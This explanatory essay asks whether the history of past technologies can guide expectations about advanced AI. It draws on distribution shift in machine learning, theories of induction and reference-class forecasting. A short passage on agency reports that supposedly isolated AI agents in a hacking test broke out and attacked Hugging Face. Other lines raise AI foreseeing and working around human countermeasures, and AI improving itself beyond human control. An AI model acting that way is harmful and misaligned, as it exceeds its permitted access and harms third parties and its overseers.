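# Is advanced AI out of distribution? What past experience of technology can tell us about systems without precedent

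## What it means to call advanced AI out of distribution

In machine learning, a case is out of distribution when the process that produced the observed cases would rarely or never produce it. For a program that learned to recognise animals from photographs, a cartoon of an animal is out of distribution. People who argue about the future of artificial intelligence (AI) have borrowed the phrase for the broader claim that an AI system more capable than people would differ so much from earlier technologies that the history of those technologies gives little evidence about it.

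People mostly call advanced AI out of distribution in reply to the argument that many technologies have been feared and all of them proved manageable. The reply is that AI lies outside that sample. Versions of both positions appeared in the press in autumn 2026. ITWeb's *We need AI governance, not superintelligence hype* compared the alarm over AI to the Y2K scare, the fear that computers would fail on 1 January 2000 because many of them stored years as two digits. It argued that talk of an apocalypse made a repairable engineering problem look beyond human control. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from the AI company Anthropic, took the other position. "No other human activity poses this level of danger," he wrote in a post that Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* quotes with some scorn.

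*Why They Disagree* (2025) analysed what leading optimists and pessimists about AI said on a popular podcast, and traced their differences mainly to causal models and forecasts rather than values. The Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 forecasters and domain experts who disagreed about the danger; the concerned experts among them put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at 20%. Such collaborations take months and, according to *Why They Disagree*, have produced little convergence. In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) attribute the disagreement to rival views of how technology has changed over history, which technical knowledge of AI cannot settle.

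### The term in machine learning

The simplest relevant kind of program learns from pairs of an input, such as a photograph, and a label, such as "cat". These pairs are called the training data. Its developers then try it on new pairs, called the test data, and count the errors.

*Adversarial Examples* (2018) states the assumption that makes the error count informative, which is that the pairs are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.). Independent means that knowing one pair gives no information about the next, and identically distributed means that a single probability distribution produced them all. Drawing balls from an urn, and putting each one back before drawing the next, satisfies both conditions. Under these conditions, the test data differ only by chance from the cases the program will handle later, and a large enough test makes the effect of chance small.

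Now suppose the later cases come from somewhere else. Write $P(X,Y)$ for the distribution of inputs $X$ together with labels $Y$. *Understanding and Testing Generalization of Deep Networks on Out-of-Distribution Data* (2021) defines out-of-distribution data by the inequality

$$P_{\text{train}}(X,Y) \neq P_{\text{test}}(X,Y).$$

The developers have data from only the training side of this inequality. A program can therefore score perfectly on everything they have collected, and they cannot tell from the score that the world outside is different.

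The joint distribution is a product, $P(X,Y) = P(X)\,P(Y \mid X)$, and either factor can change. Statisticians call it covariate shift when the distribution of inputs, $P(X)$, changes but the relation between inputs and labels, $P(Y \mid X)$, stays the same. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) describes a program that learns to tell cats from dogs in photographs and is then tested on cartoons. The correct labels have not changed, since a cartoon cat is still a cat, but the program was not trained on cartoons. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision system that was trained on daytime images and has to work at night.

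A change in $P(Y \mid X)$ is a worse problem. Suppose a program learned to sort concert reviews into favourable and unfavourable when "sick" was a complaint, and younger reviewers then start to use the word as praise. The same text now has the opposite correct label. *Drift Happens* (2026) and most of the literature call this concept drift or concept shift. Training on more of the old reviews would only make the program more confident in the wrong label. In the cartoon example, the same rule is correct for both the old and the new inputs, and there are theorems on how much accuracy is retained.

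Terminology varies. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) uses "concept shift" for the appearance of new classes, as when someone shows a horse to a program that can only answer "cat" or "dog".

A program does not necessarily fail out of distribution. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) says that a shift *can* degrade performance. The program may well sort the cartoons without a mistake, but its test score no longer justifies expecting it to.

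### From photographs to inventions

We can apply the term to technology by treating each past invention as one example. The input is what the invention was like, and the label is whether people managed it. The new case is a system that plans, acts, and may improve its own successors.

The translation is loose because past inventions are not independent random samples. Electricity made the computer possible, and the computer made the internet possible. There are also perhaps a few dozen inventions rather than millions, and historians could dispute the label of each. So there is no $P_{\text{train}}$ that anyone could estimate, and calling advanced AI out of distribution is a judgement about its likeness to past inventions, not a measurement.

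The distinction between the two shifts is still useful for advanced AI. Under the old rule, people notice harm, then repair, regulate or abandon the thing that causes it. Advanced AI may be only a strange input to that rule, like the cartoon cat. Or the rule may have depended on something that advanced AI removes. The Y2K fault, for example, stayed where it was while programmers looked for it. If people managed past technologies because none could foresee their countermeasures and work around them, then a technology that can do so changes the relation between inputs and outcomes. Like the old concert reviews, a long record of success under the old relation would then be of little use for predicting outcomes under the new one.

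Those who think the relation changes usually cite some combination of four properties: generality, agency, capability above the human level, and a role in the system's own development. AI systems in 2026 have each of these to some degree, and earlier technologies had traces of them.

Electricity and the internet were also general technologies, used in almost every trade, and Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor count both as "normal" in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). But earlier machines were not general across mental work. Current models write software, work on mathematics and break into computers, which is a wide range of mental work, though far from all of it.

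Agency is the pursuit of a goal over many steps without a person choosing each one. A vivid example came in July 2026, when agents from the AI company OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, a repository of open AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimated in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 700 of roughly 1,200 supposedly isolated agents joined the attack. People who think advanced AI is out of distribution can point out that no earlier technology, such as the dynamo, did anything like this, while those who disagree can point out that people discovered the attack, contained the agents and published reports.

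AI has long exceeded human ability in narrow fields such as chess, and this now extends to research. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that thousands of coordinated agents had produced a formal proof addressing the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. Rafizadeh's *What if superintelligence were to make the world a better place?* takes this as an early signal of far larger leaps. Superintelligence, a hypothetical AI system that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental work, would be much more than a collection of such feats. ITWeb doubts that it is a single thing at all, because the word combines speed, recall, reasoning and judgement into one quantity that can simply increase.

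The remaining property is AI's role in making better AI. Anthropic (June 2026), in *When AI builds itself*, stated that its model Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company merged in May. The figure is the company's own, and writing code is a smaller matter than deciding what to build. *But AI is Different*, a 2026 essay against the out-of-distribution argument, denies that current systems improve themselves at all, because computing power limits progress and yet no firm dismisses its programmers to buy more of it. That denial seems too strong given Anthropic's figure. Self-improvement comes in degrees, though, and a weak form is decades old. In a mailing-list debate among Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998), Damien Sullivan pointed out that engineers already used each generation of chips to design the next. The strong form, in which AI improves itself without people, is still a forecast.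 In Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*, Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, warns that forthcoming models could automate AI research and improve themselves beyond human capabilities.

### The two arguments, premise by premise

The argument from precedent runs as follows.

1. People feared that many earlier technologies would bring disaster.
2. In nearly all of these cases people kept the harm within bounds.
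3. Advanced AI resembles those technologies in whatever made them manageable.
4. Therefore advanced AI will probably prove manageable too.

The out-of-distribution argument can be put like this.

1. A pattern in past cases is evidence about a new case only so far as the new case resembles them in whatever produced the pattern.
2. Earlier technologies proved manageable largely because they lacked agency, general capability above the human level, and the power to improve themselves.
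3. Advanced AI will have these properties.
4. Therefore the record of earlier technologies gives little evidence about whether advanced AI will prove manageable.

People who cite the record of feared technologies usually don't argue that AI resembles them. Those who reply that AI is different usually list differences without showing that they affect whatever caused the earlier outcomes. These two missing premises, about resemblance and about causes, are the ones that conflict. People can also worry about AI while treating it as similar to past technologies. ITWeb is impatient with talk of superintelligence, but it cites the tobacco industry's fight against public health measures as a warning from history, which implies that the record is less reassuring than it is made out to be.

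The conclusion of the out-of-distribution argument concerns evidence. It is not a forecast. Let $M$ stand for "advanced AI proves manageable" and $R$ for the record of past technologies. By Bayes' rule,

$$\frac{P(M \mid R)}{P(\text{not } M \mid R)} = \frac{P(M)}{P(\text{not } M)} \times \frac{P(R \mid M)}{P(R \mid \text{not } M)}.$$

If the record has no bearing on advanced AI, it would look the same whether $M$ is true or false, so the last fraction equals 1. Someone who would have given even odds without the record should still give even odds, and someone with other grounds for nine to one in favour of safety should keep those odds. Only someone whose confidence came from the record has to change their odds, and they can become less confident of safety without becoming afraid.

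We need a further premise to conclude that an out-of-distribution AI is dangerous or safe, and writers supply opposite ones. Rafizadeh finds hope in how unlike AI is to anything before it, because humans evolved under scarcity and tribal competition but machines did not, so they need not inherit the urge to dominate. Kornetzke (2026), in *Morning Musings on AI Superintelligence*, shares the common fears but objects to the leap from "vastly more intelligent" to "may eventually exterminate us", since such a system could also negotiate, deter, or leave the planet. These are guesses, and we would expect them to point in different directions if being out of distribution implies nothing about the outcome.

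The strongest objection to calling advanced AI out of distribution is that no evidence could refute the claim. *But AI is Different* argues that people can dismiss any base rate or analogy by imagining a powerful enough future system, and that no observation of present systems can count against an imagined one. The objection is fair when the system is described so vaguely that it can differ in whatever way the debate requires. It is much weaker when someone names the system's properties in advance and says why each one matters, because evidence can then bear on whether the system will have those properties and whether they matter. A commenter under the essay, a self-described autonomous AI agent, raised the converse objection that putting an unprecedented system into a class of past cases is as much a choice as taking it out of one.

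The history of technology can be a useful guide to a few questions about a system even when the system lies far outside past experience on most others. Another commenter trusts that history on how fast AI will spread through the economy, but distrusts it on whether AI will automate all mental work, because electricity and television never had a mechanism for doing so. Hal Finney made a related point in the 1998 debate, in response to the claim that humans could no more understand superhuman minds than insects can understand humans. He pointed out that butterflies avoid large animals, including humans, and to that extent their crude model of the world predicts human behaviour correctly.

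### Von Neumann and Vinge

The idea that history might stop being a guide is older than machine learning. People usually trace it to a remark by the mathematician John von Neumann, which survives only as a paraphrase in *John von Neumann* (Ulam, 1958), an obituary written by his friend. Ulam recalled a conversation about how the accelerating progress of technology seemed to approach "some essential singularity" beyond which human affairs as we know them could not continue. His account does not mention machines that outthink people.

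Von Neumann's own essay on the subject, *Can We Survive Technology?* (1955), is more divided than the remark suggests. He wrote that the crisis of technology would probably develop "far beyond all earlier patterns", because industrial societies had absorbed the strains of new technology since the eighteenth century by spreading over more territory, and they were now running out of it. In other words, the relation between new technology and the strain it put on society had changed because there was little room left to expand. Yet the essay ends by appealing to precedent, saying that humanity has faced "similar tests before" and seems to have a talent for coming through, "after varying amounts of trouble".

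In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993) treated superhuman intelligence as central to the singularity, and remarked that von Neumann still seemed to have normal progress in mind. Vinge described the creation of greater-than-human intelligence as a point where "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". (Another version, *Technological Singularity*, has "our old models", which leaves room for new ones.) But he still relied on an existing model, the steady trend in computer hardware, to date the event, and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He admitted that he had only analogies for what would follow, chiefly the rise of humankind among the animals. He judged from these that the world afterwards could be "pretty bad", and that human extinction was possible.

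Five years later the economist Robin Hanson pressed Vinge on it, in the debate among Finney and colleagues. Drawing on the history of growth, Hanson asked why faster minds should bring an explosion. Progress had sped up greatly over a hundred thousand years with no change in the speed of the human brain, and computers had become enormously faster over the twentieth century without much effect on the rate of progress. Vinge replied that he was claiming only that superhuman intelligence was a plausible result if technical progress went on for another few years, and that the progress that followed would be harder to understand than any before it. The form of the world afterwards was "not at all specified or restricted". Hanson gave up the discussion after concluding that by "singularity" Vinge seemed to mean only that "big changes will come when we get superhumans".

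## When a pattern holds outside the cases it was drawn from

Hanson used the history of growth to judge a world with superhuman minds, and Vinge doubted that the old models would work there. Their exchange raises the general question of what justifies extending a pattern beyond the cases that showed it. The Scottish philosopher David Hume argued in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739) that the cases alone never justify extending it.

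In Hume's example, we expect a loaf of bread to nourish us because every similar-looking loaf we have eaten has done so. As Henderson reconstructs his argument in *The Problem of Induction*, this inference presupposes that cases we have not observed resemble those we have, an assumption she calls the Uniformity Principle. Hume saw only two ways to argue for it. Pure reasoning can prove only what nobody could deny without contradiction, and there is no contradiction in a loaf that looks like the others but poisons us. An argument from experience would infer that the principle will keep holding because it has held so far, which assumes the principle itself. Hume attributed our expectation to custom, a habit of mind that repetition produces whether or not any argument supports it, and he did not recommend that people give it up.

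Russell (1912), in *On Induction*, gave an example that people still cite. A man feeds a chicken every day of its life, then wrings its neck. Russell remarked that the chicken would have done better with "more refined views" about how uniform nature is. More data would not have helped, because the chicken had its longest record of being fed on the morning it died, and the man presumably fed it for the same reason he killed it.

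Russell thought we should settle for probability, and he pointed out that a probability is always relative to what someone knows. A man who has seen many white swans, and knows nothing else relevant, can reasonably expect the next one to be white. If he also knows that colour varies widely within many animal species, he should be less sure, though he has seen the same swans.

### Grue

Hume had asked why we may extend a pattern at all, and the American philosopher Nelson Goodman added the problem of which pattern to extend. In one version of his example, an emerald is "grue" if it is green and someone examines it before 1 January 2030, or if it is blue and nobody examines it before then. Every emerald examined so far is green, and therefore also grue. If we extend the pattern "all emeralds are green", we expect emeralds first examined in 2030 to be green, but the same reasoning applied to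 "all emeralds are grue" leads us to expect blue ones. Examining more green emeralds before that date cannot settle the matter, because each one fits both descriptions.

Goodman argued that we can't dismiss "grue" just because its definition mentions a date. He added a second word, "bleen", for things that are blue if someone examines them before the date and green otherwise. To a person who had grown up with "grue" and "bleen", "green" would be the word that needed a date, since it would mean "grue if examined before 2030 and bleen otherwise". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* (2014) concludes that anyone who learns by induction needs to distinguish predicates that we can project onto new cases from those that we can't. The form of the inference does not supply that distinction.

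The record of technology raises the same problem. "People manage the technologies they fear" and "people manage the technologies they fear as long as people are the most capable planners around" fit every past invention equally well, but they lead to different predictions about a system that plans better than people do. The extra condition in the second differs from the one in "grue", even if it may look as contrived, because someone can offer a reason why it would matter. Nobody has a reason why the color of emeralds would depend on the date. So the dispute depends on whether the reason offered for the extra condition is a good one.

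### Bismuth and wax

The philosopher of science John Norton has a theory of where such reasons come from. In *A Material Theory of Induction* (2003), he compares two inferences: some samples of the element bismuth melt at 271 °C, so all samples do; and some samples of wax melt at 91 °C, so all samples do. The wording is the same, but chemists will publish the melting point of bismuth from a few samples, and nobody should trust the claim about wax.

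Norton's explanation is that the inferences rely on different facts. Bismuth is an element, and samples of an element generally have the same physical properties, though a few elements, such as sulphur, have several solid forms with different melting points. Wax is a name for various mixtures of hydrocarbons, which lack this uniformity. Norton calls the fact that justifies an inference its material postulate, and holds that every good inductive inference has one. Such facts hold only for particular subjects, so Norton concludes that "all induction is local".

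Norton argues that we can't rescue a general rule by restricting it to uniform kinds of thing, because unless we mention specific facts about bismuth and wax, "uniform" ends up meaning only "such that the rule works". He replies similarly to the philosopher W. V. O. Quine, who thought that "green" is projectible and "grue" is not because only "green" names a natural kind. Scientists use their current theories to find out which kinds are natural, so the general rule again depends on particular facts.

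The theory is useful in practice because it moves the risk of error into a factual claim, which people can investigate. They can do little to assess that risk when it lies in a general rule such as "what holds of some holds of all". Norton notes that before modern chemistry, it was hard to know which properties would be the same in every sample of a substance. When chemists learned which substances were elements and compounds and which were mixtures, their inferences became much stronger without any new rule of reasoning.

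On this view, the material postulate of the argument from precedent is that advanced AI resembles earlier technologies in whatever made them manageable. Without that postulate, a list of feared technologies that turned out well is like a list of wax samples, and a longer list would not help much. People who reject the argument also need a licensing fact, about why agency or superhuman ability would affect how manageable a technology is.

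Norton also claims that his theory escapes Hume's problem, but Kelly (2010), in *Hume, Norton, and Induction Without Rules*, argues that not all induction can be local. Just before anyone made a first inductive inference, people knew only what they had observed and what followed from it logically. On Norton's theory, they could go further only if they already knew a fact that licensed the inference. But a fact like the uniformity of elements goes well beyond observation, so they could have learned it only through an earlier induction, and there had been none. Kelly also cites historical work by Marc Lange on astronomers and ecologists who had almost no relevant theory but were still right to extend the regularities they saw. Worrall (2010), in *For universal rules, against induction*, similarly objects that Norton's local inferences must involve general principles if they are any good.

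Norton (2014), in *A material dissolution of the problem of induction*, answered that attempts to bring the regress back depend on an "unsustainable, hierarchical empiricism", roughly the idea that knowledge rises in layers from bare observation. Kelly's objection still seems strong as a point about the foundations of knowledge. It is much weaker against Norton's account of working practice, which Kelly himself finds attractive. People who argue about AI already have a good deal of economics, engineering and history to draw on, so they are far from making their first induction. Defenders of precedent can take from Kelly the point that a bare regularity may deserve some weight even when nobody can explain it.

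### Outside the data, inside the theory

A pendulum shows how far a good licensing fact can carry an inference. The textbook formula for its period, the time it takes to swing across and back, is

$$T_0 = 2\pi\sqrt{\frac{L}{g}},$$

where $L$ is its length and $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity. The angle of release does not appear. A student who lets a one-metre pendulum go from various angles up to 10 degrees will measure about 2.01 seconds every time, and may well conclude that the angle makes no difference. It does make one, but at 10 degrees the true period is only 0.2% longer than the formula gives. That is four thousandths of a second, too little for a hand-held stopwatch.

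Now let the student replace the string with a light, stiff rod, so that the pendulum can start from above its pivot.

| Angle of release | Small-swing formula | Full equation of motion | True period ÷ formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10° | 2.006 s | 2.010 s | 1.002 |
| 90° | 2.006 s | 2.368 s | 1.180 |
| 170° | 2.006 s | 4.894 s | 2.439 |

At 90 degrees the true period is 18% longer than the formula gives, and at 170 degrees the formula gives less than half of it. No measurement below 10 degrees would have warned the student. The full equation of motion, on the other hand, is right at every angle, apart from friction:

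$$\frac{d^2\theta}{dt^2} = -\frac{g}{L}\sin\theta.$$

Here $\theta$ is the angle from the vertical in radians. The small-swing formula comes from putting $\theta$ in place of $\sin\theta$. At 10 degrees that is harmless, since $\theta$ is 0.1745 and $\sin\theta$ is 0.1736. At 170 degrees $\theta$ is 2.967, but $\sin\theta$ is 0.1736 again, so the shortcut makes the pull at the point of release seventeen times too strong. A real pendulum creeps away from the top. For a release angle $\theta_0$, the full equation gives the period

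$$T = T_0 \cdot \frac{2}{\pi}\int_0^{\pi/2}\frac{d\varphi}{\sqrt{1-\sin^2(\theta_0/2)\,\sin^2\varphi}}.$$

The factor after $T_0$ is close to 1 for small swings and grows without limit towards 180 degrees, where the pendulum balances upright.

A release from 170 degrees is therefore far outside the student's data but well within the range of the theory. Gravity and the rod are the same at 170 degrees as at 10, and the evidence for the laws of motion comes from falling stones and planets as well as from pendulums. Russell similarly argued that we have more evidence for the laws of motion than for the rule that the sun rises every day, because the sunrise is only one of countless cases of those laws. The rule that unsupported bodies fall has exceptions such as balloons, but the laws of motion and gravitation explain both the balloon and the falling stone. Someone who knows these laws can work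 out beforehand where the rule will fail, rather than having to discover each exception by running into it.

Physicists have relied on calculations of this kind for events that nobody had observed, but there is no equation of motion for how societies manage their inventions. The claim that people manage the technologies they fear is much more like the student's formula. It summarises what has happened over a certain range, and it may or may not hold outside that range.

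### How much accuracy survives a shift

Machine learning has a theorem about what happens to a rule when the cases change. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, considered a spam filter whose developers trained it on email from one group of people and now want to offer it to a new user. The group's email is the source and the new user's email is the target. If we leave out the terms that allow for finite samples, their bound is

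$$\varepsilon_T(h) \;\le\; \varepsilon_S(h) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}(D_S, D_T) + \lambda.$$

The filter is $h$, and $\varepsilon_T(h)$ is the share of the new user's email that it gets wrong. The source error, $\varepsilon_S(h)$, is the share of the group's email that it gets wrong, which the developers can measure.

The middle term measures how different the two bodies of email are. $\mathcal{H}$ is the set of all the rules that the learning method could have produced. Any two of these rules disagree on some fraction of messages in the source and some fraction in the target. The middle term is the largest difference between those two fractions across all pairs of rules. It is large when the new user receives kinds of messages that cause rules that agreed on the source to disagree. Estimating it doesn't require knowing which messages are spam. In practice, Ben-David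 and colleagues approximated it by training a second program to predict which body of text an item came from, with less accurate predictions indicating that the two bodies were more similar.

The last term, $\lambda$, is the error of the best single rule for both:

$$\lambda = \min_{h' \in \mathcal{H}}\left[\varepsilon_S(h') + \varepsilon_T(h')\right].$$

If everyone agrees about what counts as spam, some rule works well for both the new user and everyone else, so $\lambda$ is small. But if the new user enjoys the newsletters that everyone else reports, no rule can satisfy them all. The same problem arises with the concert reviews in which "sick" changed its meaning.

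The proof compares the filter with the best joint rule, $h^*$. The filter's error on the target is at most the error of $h^*$ there plus the rate at which the two disagree there. By the definition of the middle term, that disagreement rate is at most the rate in the source plus the middle term. In the source, the two can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so they disagree no more often than the sum of their source errors. Adding these up gives the bound. For example, with a source error of 3%, a middle term of 10% and a $\lambda$ of 4%, the filter makes errors on at most 17% of the new user's email. With a $\lambda$ of 60%, the bound rises to 73%, which is too high to be useful, although the filter might still do well.

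Nobody can estimate $\lambda$ from the source, because part of it is an error rate on the target. Measuring that rate requires target messages already sorted into spam and not spam, and Ben-David and colleagues remark that anyone with enough of these would not need to adapt a rule from elsewhere. In their experiment, they used Amazon reviews of other products to predict whether a review of clothing was favourable. They treated $\lambda$ as negligible, on the assumption that words of praise mean the same thing whatever the product. Rules from more distant product categories made more errors on clothing, as the theory predicted. But the researchers had far too little data for the bound to give meaningful numbers. For books and DVDs the estimated distance alone was well above one half, so they used the theory as a guide to how the error would vary without relying on it for the error's size.

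They also calculated when old data stop being useful. For a problem roughly like the reviews, the threshold was about 3,130 labelled cases from the target. Above that number, it is better to ignore the source entirely, even if it is infinitely large. When there are no target cases, the source is the only data available.

We have no labelled target cases for superintelligence, since a labelled case would be a superintelligent system whose outcome we know. Past successes affect only the source error in the bound, and could reduce it to zero without changing $\lambda$. The argument from precedent rests on the assumption that one rule about which technologies people can manage is correct both for the dynamo and for a system that outthinks its makers, and critics of the argument doubt that such a rule exists.

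### Invariance

People who extend a rule without target cases usually rely on invariance, the assumption that a relation stays the same when the surrounding conditions change. Suppose some researchers want a program to recognise cows. In photographs from farms, the shape of the animal and the green of the grass both predict the label "cow". The researchers add photographs from beaches and snowfields, where the grass is gone and the shape still works. They then look for features $\phi(X)$ of the photograph for which

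$$P_e(Y \mid \phi(X))$$

is the same in every environment $e$, and they expect the relation to hold in the next environment too. This is Hume's principle again, but it concerns one relation and no longer the whole course of nature, and researchers can test it to some extent by collecting more environments.

*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) surveys earlier work in which several kinds of invariance helped models generalise under distribution shift. It suggests using invariance to predict how a model will behave on unfamiliar data, by checking whether its answers stay the same under slight transformations of the inputs. The check requires no labels, but choosing suitable transformations requires knowledge of the subject, since a photograph of a cat still shows a cat when turned upside down, while a 6 becomes a 9.

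Testing a pattern in varied environments helps only if they vary in the condition that matters. The small-swing formula holds for long and short pendulums, for heavy and light ones, and on the Moon once we put in the Moon's gravity. A student could confirm it in hundreds of settings and still go wrong at 170 degrees, because all of those settings involved small angles. Defenders of precedent can fairly point out that dynamos, vaccines and software are very different from one another, so a pattern that covers all of them is probably not an accident of one industry. Critics can reply, also correctly, that people were the most capable planners in every one of these cases. More cases like these cannot show whether the pattern depends on people being the most capable planners, as the formula depends on the angle being small.

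### Tests that were easier than they looked

A model can do badly when its training cases are unrepresentative. *What Language Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) compared models trained on an ordinary sample with models trained on a deliberately skewed one, and tested both on ordinary cases. The score is the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so guessing would score 0.5. On a data set about incomes, models trained on the ordinary sample scored 0.809 and those trained on the skewed sample scored 0.414, worse than guessing. On a data set about strokes, the scores were 0.842 and 0.608.

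A method that gave the handicapped model prior knowledge from a language model raised these scores to 0.745 and 0.694, closing 84% of the gap for incomes and 37% for strokes. The result fits Norton's account fairly well, since facts from elsewhere improved an inference that the sample could not support. But such facts can help unevenly, and LLMProc, another method in the comparison, scored only 0.452 on strokes, lower than the model with no help.

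Good results need more care, because a test labeled "out of distribution" may contain mostly familiar cases. *TabularMath* (2026) turned school arithmetic problems into tables of inputs and answers. Models learned from the rows with smaller answers and then had to predict the larger ones. In the main setting, 96.2% of the test answers were larger than any in the training data, which suggests extrapolation, but on average 82.3% of the test queries had every main input inside its training range. In 33 of the 100 families of problems, all the test queries did. *TabularMath* acknowledges that the inputs shifted only mildly.

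The benchmark therefore scores the two kinds of query separately. PySR, a program that searches for a formula to fit the data, was right on 76.5% of the queries inside the range and 69.8% of those outside it. The drop was small for the same reason that the full pendulum equation still works at 170 degrees. If a program has found the formula that produces the answers, it matters little whether it has seen numbers of that size before.

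A better-known case is CLIP, an OpenAI model that learned to match pictures with captions. CLIP did well on sketches and other artistic renditions of objects, and many took this as evidence that it could generalise far beyond ordinary photographs. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024) found that CLIP did well largely because its training data included sketches and renditions.

Even purely numerical tests can overlap with the training data. *Positional Attention* (2024) tested networks on lists of numbers drawn from a wider range than the training lists. Up to 44% of the test lists could still fall inside the training domain when each list had two numbers and the range was twice as wide, but at most 0.3% could when each had eight numbers and the range was ten times as wide. Researchers can check for overlap by computing the distance from every test case to its nearest neighbour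 in the training data, as *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) did for networks that write small programs. The distance was close to zero for the tests meant as interpolation and much larger for those meant as extrapolation.

Historical arguments could use a similar check. People sometimes argue that humanity can cope with another unprecedented technology because it has coped with others before. Those past successes are evidence about extrapolation only if the earlier technologies were new in a way that affected whether people could manage them. If they were new only in other ways, people were interpolating.

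### What the borrowed term leaves open

How far new cases are from earlier ones depends on what is compared. *Cognitively Decoupled Meta-Induction for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2026) tested models on three sets of tasks progressively further from the training tasks: new subtasks, new tasks and whole new categories. None of the rule templates behind these tasks had appeared in training, so the overlap in templates was 0% for all three sets. The researchers also compared the abilities the tasks require, on a scale from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (identical). The overlap in abilities was 0.74 for the new subtasks, 0.51 for the new tasks and 0.29 for the new categories.

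Advanced AI can also be described in more than one way. It has many precedents if we describe it as a product that firms build, sell and insure, and that needs chips and electricity, but hardly any if we describe it as something that forms plans and can anticipate the people who try to stop it. Both descriptions are accurate, and deciding which to use when we calculate a frequency from past cases is known as the reference class problem.

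It is also too easy to find some feature in which a new technology is unprecedented. Suppose we had thirty past inventions, scored each of them on some feature such as speed of adoption, and then drew one more from the same process. The newcomer would be equally likely to take any of the 31 places in the ranking, so the chance that it fell outside the range of the other thirty is 2 in 31, or about 6.5%. For ten unrelated features, the chance that it falls outside on at least one of them is

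$$1 - \left(\tfrac{29}{31}\right)^{10} \approx 49\%,$$

and for twenty features it is about 74%. A perfectly ordinary invention would thus probably be unprecedented in something, provided that we looked at enough features. A long list of ways in which AI is new is weak evidence that the past is no guide to it. A single feature can be strong evidence if there is independent reason to think that it controls the outcome, as the angle does for the pendulum.

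Even this calculation makes the borrowed term seem to fit better than it does, because it assumes that inventions arise at random, when they build on one another. The strict definition of "out of distribution" requires knowing how rarely the history of invention would produce a system more capable than people, and nobody can say. When people apply the phrase to AI, they can defend the claim that some condition behind the past outcomes will be absent.

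## Choosing the class of past cases

In *The Logic of Chance*, the logician John Venn imagined John Smith, an Englishman with tuberculosis. Suppose that nine out of ten English people who move to Madeira are harmed by the move, while nine out of ten people with tuberculosis who move there benefit. Smith's chance of benefiting is 10% if we count him among the English and 90% if we count him among people with tuberculosis. Both figures are accurate, so he needs some other reason to choose between them when deciding whether to go.

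A reference class is the set of past cases we use to estimate how likely an outcome is in a new case, and the base rate is how often that outcome occurred in the set. The reference class problem arises because every event has countless features and so belongs to countless classes, often with different base rates.

We could look only at consumptive English people. A commenter under *Contrarianism and reference class forecasting* (2009), a post on the web forum LessWrong, recommends intersecting the proposed classes in this way to get a smaller and more relevant one. This requires separate records for the smaller class, because we can't work out its rate from the rates for the larger ones. Suppose 1,000 English people and 1,000 consumptives have moved to Madeira, and 100 people belong to both groups. Venn's figures are consistent with all 100 having got better or all 100 having got worse. The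 philosopher Hans Reichenbach advised using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. This is sensible, but it makes the answer depend on which records people happened to keep, and every further detail about Smith leaves fewer cases like his.

Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argued that all the main accounts of probability run into versions of this problem, not only the one that defines probability as a frequency. Someone who treats probability as a degree of belief, for instance, still has to decide which facts about Smith should determine how confident to be.

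The problem is less serious for someone who makes many predictions at once. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* (2025) argues that statistical tools can then reduce it efficiently, although they cannot solve it for an individual case. An insurer with a million customers can try different groupings and see which predicts claims best. The arrival of superintelligence would happen only once, so nobody can test different groupings against it in this way.

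### Where the outside view has worked

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman was once on a team writing a high-school textbook on judgement and decision-making. In McKinsey Quarterly's *How to take the 'outside view'*, he recalls asking everyone to write down how long a draft would take. The estimates ranged from one and a half to two and a half years. He then asked Seymour, the team's curriculum expert, about similar teams. According to *The outside view*, an online chapter on forecasting, Seymour replied that about 40% of them had never finished, that those that finished had taken seven to ten years, and that Kahneman's team was slightly below average. Seymour already knew this when he wrote down much the same estimate as everyone else. The team took eight years, and nobody ever used the textbook.

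Kahneman and Lovallo (1993), in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*, used the story to distinguish two ways of forecasting. The inside view starts from the details of the current case, such as the chapters already written and the obstacles ahead. The outside view ignores those details and starts from the results of similar past cases. Kahneman and Lovallo argue that people strongly prefer the inside view because they tend to see their own problems as unique, and that the resulting forecasts are too optimistic because they rely on plans.

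Planning in more detail can make a forecast worse. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky describes an experiment in *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter* (2010). One group planned exactly where, when and how they would do their Christmas shopping, and on average expected to finish more than a week before Christmas. Another group, who only gave a date, expected to finish four days before. Both groups finished about three days before. Similarly, Japanese students who expected to finish their essays ten days early finished one day early, as they said they had with such work in the past.

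The best-known evidence from outside the laboratory comes from construction. In 2002 Bent Flyvbjerg and his colleagues compared the estimated and actual costs of 258 transport projects. About nine in ten cost more than planned, and the average overrun was 45% for rail, 34% for bridges and tunnels, and 20% for roads. The British government later told planners to raise their estimates to match this record. Rail planners had to add 40% for an even chance of staying within budget, or 57% for a four-in-five chance.

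People have shopped, done homework and built railways many times, and someone can measure the result in days or pounds. The forecasters are usually the people who made the plan, and their errors mostly go in one direction, so a simple correction helps. The obstacles that delayed the last project are also still there for the next one. In each case, the task was familiar and the forecast was of how much time or money it would take. Success at this is only weak evidence that the same approach can predict whether an unfamiliar kind of event will happen at all.

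### The exchange of 2005

In October 2005, Hanson brought the distinction to a mailing-list debate about technology. In *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, Hanson (2005) asked whether people overestimate technical change because they imagine the particular process that would produce an innovation instead of looking at how long similar innovations had taken.

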